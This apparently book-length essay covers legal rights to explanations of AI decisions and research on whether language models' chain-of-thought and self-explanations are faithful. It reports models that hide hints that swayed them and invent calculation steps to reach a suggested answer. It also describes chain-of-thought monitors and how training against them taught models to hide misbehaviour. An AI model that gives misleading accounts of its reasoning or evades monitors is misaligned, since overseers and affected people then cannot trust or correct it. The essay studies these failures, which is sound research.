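Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that a company or public body bases on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, notes that, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right covers decisions in which a human takes part. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after reading the system's credit score, the applicant could ask what part the score played.

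This is also an account of the procedure, which here includes the loan officer. The phrase "main elements of the decision" suggests that she is owed an account of the output as well. The wording does not entitle her to an account of the network's computation.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date of application remained 2 August 2026. The omnibus doesn't amend Article 86 or give it a separate date, so formally the article already applies. But under the omnibus, the section that classifies systems as high-risk won't apply to the uses that Article 86 covers until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally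 high-risk until then, and so nobody can invoke the article against it.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, Article 111 would also exempt a bank's existing scoring system from Article 86.

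The EU has given some officials stronger powers than it has given the people affected by AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office may order operators of the systems it supervises to provide access to those systems as well as explanations of them.

### Specific reasons in US credit law

US law has required lenders to give reasons since long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not specific enough. The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain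 how or why a factor counted against her.

This requires a faithful account of the output, but not of the procedure or the internal computation. Such an account resembles a short feature attribution without the numbers, and the choice of baseline matters in the same way. The commentary allows lenders to compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed.

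Suppose the average applicant earns €50,000, has a debt ratio of 30% and has paid late 0.4 times. Compared with that average, our applicant loses 24 points for late payments, 20 for income and 5 for the debt ratio. Suppose also that applicants who only just passed earn €38,000 on average, with a debt ratio of 33% and one late payment. Compared with them, she loses 15 points for late payments and 2 for the debt ratio, and gains 4 for income. Her second reason for refusal is income under the first method and the debt ratio under the second, and the lender may choose either method.

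The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to opaque models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that a lender violates the law if it can't give specific and accurate reasons because its algorithm is too complex. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form when that didn't match the real one.

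Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) includes the second among the withdrawn documents. Lenders still have a duty to give specific reasons, because withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the statute or regulation it interpreted. But the regulator's explicit statement that complexity is no defence is no longer in effect, so a court would have to reach that conclusion from the regulation itself.

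An American lender could comply by writing "late payments" and "income" in its letter. The applicant would learn that her income counted against her, but not that another €5,000 would have been enough to get the loan.

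## The reasoning a language model writes before its answer

Suppose a bank gives a language model its three-term rule and an applicant's file, and asks for a decision. The model might write: "Income gives 2 × 40 = 80 points. 80 − 35 = 45. Two late payments subtract 30 points, and 45 − 30 = 15. That is below 25, so refuse." The text before the decision is called a chain of thought. An applicant who received a copy would seem to have a much fuller explanation than "late payments" and "income".

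Users can ask for a chain of thought with an instruction such as "think step by step". Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train reasoning models to write long chains of thought by default. These models may write thousands of words before they answer.

### Reasoning as part of the process

A language model computes each token from the text so far, so the "45" is already part of its input when it writes "15". In the notation of Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model draws a chain of thought c from the probabilities M(· | x), where x is the prompt, and then draws its answer from M(· | x, c). The chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, whereas a reason given after the answer cannot. To test whether it did, an engineer could change the 45 to 55 and let the model continue. If the model then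 writes 25 and approves the loan, it used the number.

Writing also extends what a model can work out. The network runs through its layers once per token and can do only a limited amount of computation in each run. Once the model has written the 45, the next run can start from it.

The notation also shows why the text may not include the whole process that produces the answer. The answer depends on x as well as c, so the applicant's birthplace could affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning. It could also affect the reasoning, by leading the model to write more about her late payments.

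Each time a language model runs, many parts of its network work at the same time. Barez and colleagues argue that a single sequence of sentences can describe at most one of these parallel routes to an answer. A model asked for √144 might recall the answer, calculate it and match the question to similar ones all at once. In their example, the model still answers 12 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning.

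The benefit of writing before answering doesn't always come from the words. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved problems they had failed once they could first write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. The dots gave the network more runs, but a reader could learn nothing from them.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought omits something that affected the answer by deliberately introducing an influence and checking whether the text mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of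 tasks. Their chains of thought never mentioned the position of the answers and instead gave other reasons for the wrong option.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a question once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a different option. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. They used six kinds:

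- the user's own opinion
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
- a black square next to the right option in a series of examples
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- grading code that accepted only one letter
- a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%, after a correction for changes of answer that would have happened by chance.

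*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six categories of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Across 498 questions, the models switched to the hinted wrong answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation, and the kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but an answer they had supposedly given earlier only 35.5%.

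DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the figure in Chen's. Young offers several possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge, another language model that read the reasoning, applied a broader standard. The choice of judge can change the result. For Qwen3.5-27B, one automatic procedure found an acknowledgment in 68.3% of cases and another found one in 98.9%.

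*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on work by an automated research system at Redwood Research, reports a rerun of Chen's test on thirty models. The rerun could not reproduce the figures for DeepSeek-R1 either. R1's reasoning scored as far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but close to the published number when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same texts. The 25% and 39% are therefore poor estimates of how often any reader would find a hint missing, though both studies found many cases where it was missing.

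Comparisons that keep the judge fixed are more informative. All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes solved a question on a second attempt without needing the hint. When questions that a model ever solved unaided were excluded, the median gap was still 19 points. This may be because a model can write a valid argument for a correct hint, but struggles to support a wrong one without saying where it came from. If so, models omit hints most often when their reasoning looks most convincing.

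People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The search terms included ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which could easily occur by chance in a long text, so the true gap may be smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear. Across 819 cases, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used none of the terms in its answers but at least one of them in 93% of its reasoning texts.

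Outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning from many of the newest closed models, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. A hint missing from the summary may have been in the original reasoning.

### A calculation that starts from the answer

Reasoning can also contain steps that the model invented to reach an answer it already had. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which a prompt gave the model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in several steps, gave the value of a cosine as 0.8, and used it to arrive at 4.

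The researchers traced the computation inside the network and found that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Since 4/5 = 0.8, a cosine of 0.8 would lead to that answer, so the model wrote 0.8. A reader could check the cosine with a calculator, but couldn't tell from the text where the wrong value came from.

In this case the text omitted the hint and also presented 0.8 as a calculated step toward the answer, when the model had got 0.8 from the suggested answer. An engineer who believed the text would look for a fault in how the model calculates cosines, and might never test what happens when users suggest answers.

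### What an omitted hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests cannot distinguish false reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A short text must leave things out, and the steps it includes may still have influenced the answer. They repeated the hint test on three small open models, using a professor's opinion, an answer key in metadata and black squares as hints. In every setting, at least 80% of the reasoning texts were unfaithful by the usual standard. They then ran other tests on these texts.

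In one test, researchers replaced the entire reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for 60% in one. Those texts had influenced the answer even though they did not mention the hint.

Another test measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. Let x be the plain question and xₕ the same question with the hint, and let c and cₕ be the reasoning that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

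direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it sees the question without the hint, followed by the reasoning it wrote for that version. The researchers then keep the question the same but replace the reasoning with what the model wrote when it saw the hint. This reasoning never mentions the hint, yet the probability rises to 40%. The increase of 30 percentage points is the hint's indirect effect, meaning its influence through the reasoning. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions.

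This is good evidence that such reasoning can affect the answer, but it does not make the text an adequate explanation. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write three arguments for B, and those arguments lead it to answer B. The arguments helped produce the answer, but a reader would not learn from them that the model would have argued for another option without the professor's opinion.

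Zaman and Srivastava also examined whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They generated 128 reasoning texts per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k texts mentions the hint:

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of texts that led to the hinted answer, m is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. For one of Google's Gemma models and the professor hint, the probability reached almost 90% at k = 16. The researchers take the increase as a sign that the models' reasoning was often incomplete rather than unfaithful.

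However, the formula also gives 90% if only 16 of 128 texts mention the hint. A user, who normally reads only one text, would then have a one-in-eight chance of learning about it. Zaman and Srivastava respond to the concern that their measure picks out favourable texts by arguing that the probability should then also have risen for the metadata and black squares, where it stayed almost flat in the small models. But it would stay flat for any hint that a model almost never mentions, whatever the reason.

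### Reasoning that the task requires

A model doesn't need to write anything down to use a hint that a professor favours option A. METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, therefore questions in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) how much the hint experiments show about harder reasoning. METR compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad, which should be most informative when a model cannot do the task without it.

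To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange in which someone bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left, and the reply gives the target answer as 4 more than the original length. The model has to calculate 3 + 8 = 11 and then 11 + 4 = 15. METR attached the clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

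METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing any reasoning. It classed a clue as trivial if the model gave the right solution a probability of at least 99%, and as requiring a chain of thought if the probability was 1% or less. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic's earlier experiments were trivial for every model it tested.

Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard, which accepts either, is looser than Chen's. METR gives the example of a clue that reads "7 + 8 * 2" and a model that writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning meets the standard because it shows the main steps, although it gives a false source for them. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it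 acknowledged the clue, models were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues make a related argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). According to Barez and colleagues' summary of this line of research, some harmful behaviour takes so much planning that a model has to do part of the planning in writing. A monitor, either a person or another model, can then look for signs of the behaviour in what the model writes.

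METR tested such a monitor, OpenAI's o3, which read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the original prompt, and had to decide whether the model had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and cleared 96.2% of the runs without one. Even for trivial clues, whose use the reasoning often left out, it detected about 99%. Reasoning can evidently show that something is wrong without stating what happened. For instance, a model might make little progress on a problem for several paragraphs and then give the right number without deriving it.

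Even at these rates, most of the monitor's alarms would be false if misconduct were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the monitor would almost certainly catch it but would also raise about 38 false alarms. METR also had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may have made them more likely to reveal that use in their reasoning. METR tried to correct for this by asking people to write prompts that would make models hide their reasoning, and reports that its results held up against modest attempts to do this.

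Training may be a greater threat than prompting. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which the training reward depended partly on what a monitor found in the reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Developers who want to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring therefore have a reason not to reward models for how it looks.

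A monitor needs only one suspicious passage to do its job, but an incomplete text can still mislead the refused applicant.

### Which steps matter

Even if a reasoning text omits nothing important, its reader may not be able to tell which of its hundreds of sentences made a difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this directly. They define the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

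A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt and the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, reaches the same final answer as in the original run. Q(s, a) is the same probability when the model continues from s followed by a. The researchers estimated both by having the model continue 50 times from each point. If 26 of the 50 continuations from just before a step reach the original answer, and 47 of the 50 from just after it do, the step has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

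Their main example comes from a competition geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences look like routine self-checking, but the first did not change the probability of the correct final answer, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

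An estimate near 50% from 50 continuations is typically off by about 7 percentage points, so small changes could be noise. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting jumps across many steps, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points. Only about 2% of steps qualified in solutions by a small Qwen model without its reasoning mode.

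The researchers then asked four language models with up to 32 billion parameters to read the solutions and rate the importance of every step. On a standard measure of how well a ranking finds rare items, the best of these judges scored about a ninth of what the noise in the data would have allowed. Du and colleagues also trained the same four models on measured examples. They checked the 0.5% of steps that each trained model considered most important:

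| Final answer of the solution | Consequential steps among the top 0.5%, stronger trained models | Approximate limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Correct | 8–16% | 72% |

The trained judges did well on wrong solutions, possibly because the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot. On correct solutions, they beat the 2% expected from guessing but missed most of the steps where the model that wrote the solution had found the way to the answer. Larger judges might do better, since the untrained judges improved with size, but the trained ones barely improved.

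This failure is partly to be expected, because a step's importance depends on what the model would have written without it, which the text doesn't show. For example, a stronger model could write the same sentence about point A when it was already certain to find the error, so the sentence would have an advantage of zero.

For the same reason, a step with no advantage may still be needed to reach the answer. In the loan example, the model needs the 45 to calculate the 15. But if someone removes "80 − 35 = 45" and lets the model continue, it will write the step again, so the probability of refusal stays the same. Du and colleagues acknowledge that advantage differs from logical necessity.

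With the reasoning mode on, the share of solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. But each continuation let the model write a complete new chain of thought, so the result shows only that it reliably reaches the right answer by writing. It doesn't show whether the model could do so without writing, which is what METR measured for its clues.

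Du and colleagues also applied their measure to a hint test. They gave a small reasoning model 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly, and added a suggestion that the author had done nothing wrong. The share of reasoning texts with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the suggestion to 15% with it, because the answer was usually settled from the start. A text might therefore pass an ordinary hint test by mentioning the suggestion, even though no sentence in it changed the likely answer.

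### Research that relies on the written reasoning

Barez and colleagues examined how often researchers treat chains of thought as accounts of a model's computation. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought reasoning, and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from each. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument relied on the reasoning being faithful. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but did not otherwise rely on it.

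The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, and in work on autonomous robots, at 14 of 37. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, too few papers for a comparison. The overall figure depends on the criterion for counting a paper. An earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put it at 244 of 1,000.

Some of the 217 papers are more at risk than others. Some diagnose a model's errors by reading its reasoning, and Du and colleagues found that the text is most informative when the answer is wrong. Others read the reasoning to watch for dangerous behaviour, and METR's results support this use when the behaviour takes several steps to work out. The medical papers are harder to defend if they offer the reasoning as the grounds for a diagnosis. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then supports it with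 textbook knowledge. A doctor can check the textbook argument and may rightly accept the diagnosis, but checking it won't reveal when a patient resembles the earlier cases and has a different disease.

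## What a language model says about how it works

People who want to know why a language model gave an answer can ask it. Its reply is called a self-explanation and, unlike a chain of thought, usually comes after the answer. The model will nearly always give one, and it will usually sound reasonable, so the difficulty is judging how reliable it is as evidence.

### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model wrongly explained how it did simple addition. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

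The researchers also traced the computation inside the network and found two parallel routes. One produced a rough total near 92. The other used a memorized rule that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together they lead to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The model's explanation is plausible, and it justifies the answer, because carrying the 1 does give 95. But it doesn't seem to describe how the model got that answer. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the experiment is better evidence that the two routes exist than that no carrying took place anywhere in the network.

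Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. People have written many explanations of column addition, so a model that learns to predict such text will write "carried the 1" when someone asks how it added two numbers. The model also has to predict what follows "36 + 59 =", but the training text doesn't show how to do that inside a network, so the model develops whatever computation works. This kind of training doesn't reward the model for giving an explanation that matches its computation.

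### People who misreport their own reasons

People's explanations of their own choices can fail in a similar way. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe laying out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asking 52 passers-by which was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

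Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation fall back on common ideas about why anyone would prefer one pair of stockings to another, because they don't observe the causes of their own choices. As evidence, they cited experiments in which outsiders' guesses about what would influence the participants closely matched the participants' own reports.

In a 2005 test of how people explain their own choices, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it, but sometimes used a card trick to swap in the rejected one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that appeared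 only in the photograph they were now holding. The researchers called this choice blindness.

In the stockings experiment, the researchers introduced a cause, as in the hint tests for chains of thought. The card trick instead swapped the outcome, so participants had no true reason to report and must have made one up. Neither experiment let researchers examine the process itself, which they were able to do for the model's sum of 36 + 59.

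These experiments show that a sincere and fluent explanation can be wrong, but they don't show how often. The psychologists chose situations in which people would be unlikely to notice the real cause, but someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can accurately report that they carried the 1. To judge self-explanations in general, researchers need to test them on ordinary questions.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

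*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its answer to a similar question. For example, a model read a description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. The researchers then chose a second patient from the same dataset who differed from the first in at most two respects, such as age. Another model, the predictor, saw both descriptions and the first answer, and predicted what the tested model would decide about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

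If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations provide. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.50 percentage points, or a gain of about 35%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean that the predictors did better without the explanations.

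The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as disease, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five predictors judged each model's explanations. Every model had an overall gain, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for a small Gemma 3 model. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

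This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations of ordinary answers carry information. However, part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too often that the second answer would differ from the first. Without an explanation, the predictor Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 20% when it had the explanation. Better predictors gained less from explanations. Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%, while Gemini 3 Flash, tested on fewer pairs, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%. A perceptive reader may therefore learn less from a self-explanation than the averages suggest.

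The models also gave their explanations either before or after the answer, at random. An explanation that came first could have influenced the answer, making the two more likely to agree.

### A principle that changed with the victims

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading it. Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model.

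In one scenario, a car would kill four men if it went straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the genders, so that going straight would kill the women. The principle still required the car to go straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 reversed its choice in a similar way.

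Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, though this is less likely when two models make the same reversal. If the reversals were not due to chance, the stated principle can't have been the whole reason for the first choice. An auditor who read only that first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

Moral dilemmas were the hardest of the seven subjects, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For one Gemma 3 model the gain on moral dilemmas was −30%, so reading what the model wrote about its moral choices made predictions of them worse.

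Mayne and colleagues conclude, however, that misleading explanations arise mostly because models describe poorly how they use the facts that matter most to the task. Hidden bias does not seem to be the usual cause. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing someone's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not. Some errors also arise because models answer inconsistently. Even always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have given a gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

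### What an outsider could have guessed

An explanation can help someone predict a model's outputs even if it contains no self-knowledge. If a model classifies a patient as having heart disease, any competent doctor could suggest likely reasons, and some would be right. Nisbett and Wilson made this comparison when they asked outsiders to guess the reasons for other people's behavior.

*Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model trained to predict its own behaviour with a second model trained to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. Mayne and colleagues adapted this comparison to explanations by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question.

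| Family of the tested models | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's explanations of itself were more useful to predictors than another model's explanations of it, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge. But explanations from other models provided 88–95% of the benefit, so most of the useful information was also available from another well-informed model.

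The remaining advantage has several possible causes. Models that write a chain of thought may be able to consult it when they explain themselves. The Gemma 3 models don't write one, so their smaller advantage must have another source, which Mayne and colleagues call an introspection effect. A simpler possibility is that the same training shaped both the decisions and the explanations. A model that has learned to treat age as the main sign of heart disease may use age to decide and mention age in its explanation, even if the explanation doesn't draw on that particular decision.

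An explanation that helps people predict a model's answers can still be wrong about how the model produces them. Someone who believes that Claude carried the 1 when adding 36 and 58 will correctly predict that it answers 94, even if Claude computed the sum another way.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

Researchers can also ask a model for a counterfactual explanation of its own answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models label film reviews as positive or negative. They asked each model to edit a review just enough to change its own label, then had it label the edited review. A second task concerned the logical relation between two sentences.

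Among ten open models with 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, larger models succeeded more often. The share of labels that flipped rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

In one version of the test, the researchers had the model identify the main evidence for its label before it edited the text. This made its explanations more plausible, because the edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important. It also made them less faithful, because the edits generally flipped the label less often.

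A high flip rate doesn't prove self-knowledge either. A model that changes "wonderful" to "dreadful" throughout a review will flip its own label, and probably the label of every other competent model. Larger models may just be better at writing a convincing bad review. Comparing how often the same edits flip other models' labels would help distinguish self-knowledge from writing skill.

### Reporting an injected concept

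*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests more directly whether a model has any access to its own internal states. To get a list of numbers that roughly represents a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the network's internal values after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average values for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network and asked whether it detected anything, adding these numbers to its internal values while it replied.

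Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate. The description must also depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This influence must not pass through text the model has already written, because the model could then draw conclusions from its own words, as any outsider could. Finally, the model must register the state, not just express it. A model that has been made more likely to write "love" will complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", but this doesn't show that the model is aware of the influence.

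Asking the model whether it notices an injected thought addresses the last criterion, because pushing it towards the word "dust" does not by itself make it answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, and injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Neither lucky guessing nor a general tendency to agree easily explains these results.

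In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognized the injected concept. Even successful replies often described how the thought felt, which Lindsey could not verify and the model may have invented.

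Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to write that. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier internal values, it tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. A misplaced "bread" is much more conspicuous than a swapped face, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was better than people at noticing switches.

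The injection test gives similar results on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B could not do the task after basic training alone. At that stage, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. Experiments on OLMo, another open model, traced the ability to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it.

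The same study found that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms. Naming is less surprising, because adding "bread" to a late layer makes the network more likely to write "bread". For detection, some parts of the network respond to the injection and suppress the parts that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

These mechanisms react to a large, artificial disturbance. There was no such disturbance when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and to explain its answer the model would have had to describe two ordinary routes through its network. An applicant who asks why a model refused her is also asking about a normal computation. The ability to notice abnormal computations may not help a model tell her which facts influenced its decision.

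### Training a model to describe itself

Models may be able to report more than they do by default. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, suppressing the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from zero to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, adding a single trained list of numbers to the network's internal values raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used in the training, without increasing false alarms.

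In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a more general approach. Developers would ask a model to describe its behaviour, observe what it does, and score the pair 0 if they match and −1 if they don't. They would then train the model to raise its average score. For example, a model might state which of two requests it would refuse, and the developers would then make both requests. To check a statement of confidence, they would have the model answer a question many times and compare its stated chance of being right with the share of answers that were right.

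In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller model to choose between options such as loans or holidays according to randomly generated weights. For example, a model might give twice as much weight to a loan's fees as to its length. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately. Their reports improved with further training on accurate ones, including for decisions that the researchers had not trained them to make. Since the weights were random, the models could not have copied the right answers from human explanations. Their reports are therefore stronger evidence of self-knowledge than a sensible account of a medical decision. However, a weight only describes how the output varies with the input, not the computation behind it.

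Developers can make a model's description of itself match its behavior in two ways. If a bank's model states that it ignores place of birth but penalizes applicants born abroad, developers could train it to correct the statement or drop the penalty. Pres and colleagues want to use both methods. Removing the penalty is better for future applicants, but it doesn't make the explanation an earlier applicant received more faithful.

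Training for consistency can also reward empty answers. "I considered many factors" fits almost any decision, so a model could improve its score by giving vague answers. Pres and colleagues recognize this kind of risk and recommend combining the consistency score with rewards for helpful and specific answers.

Deciding what to compare the descriptions with is harder. If developers scored them against outputs, they would accept "I carried the 1", because carrying gives 95. To reject it, they would need to score descriptions against the internal computation. Pres and colleagues suggest using interchange interventions. Researchers could copy some internal values from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of", and see whether the output changes from "France" to "Italy". They would then reward the model for correctly describing the effect of the change. According to Pres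 and colleagues, earlier work has trained models with a similar objective. But researchers have to make these measurements before they can train the model to report them, so a trustworthy self-explanation of this kind depends on first examining the network from outside.

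## Examining the computation itself

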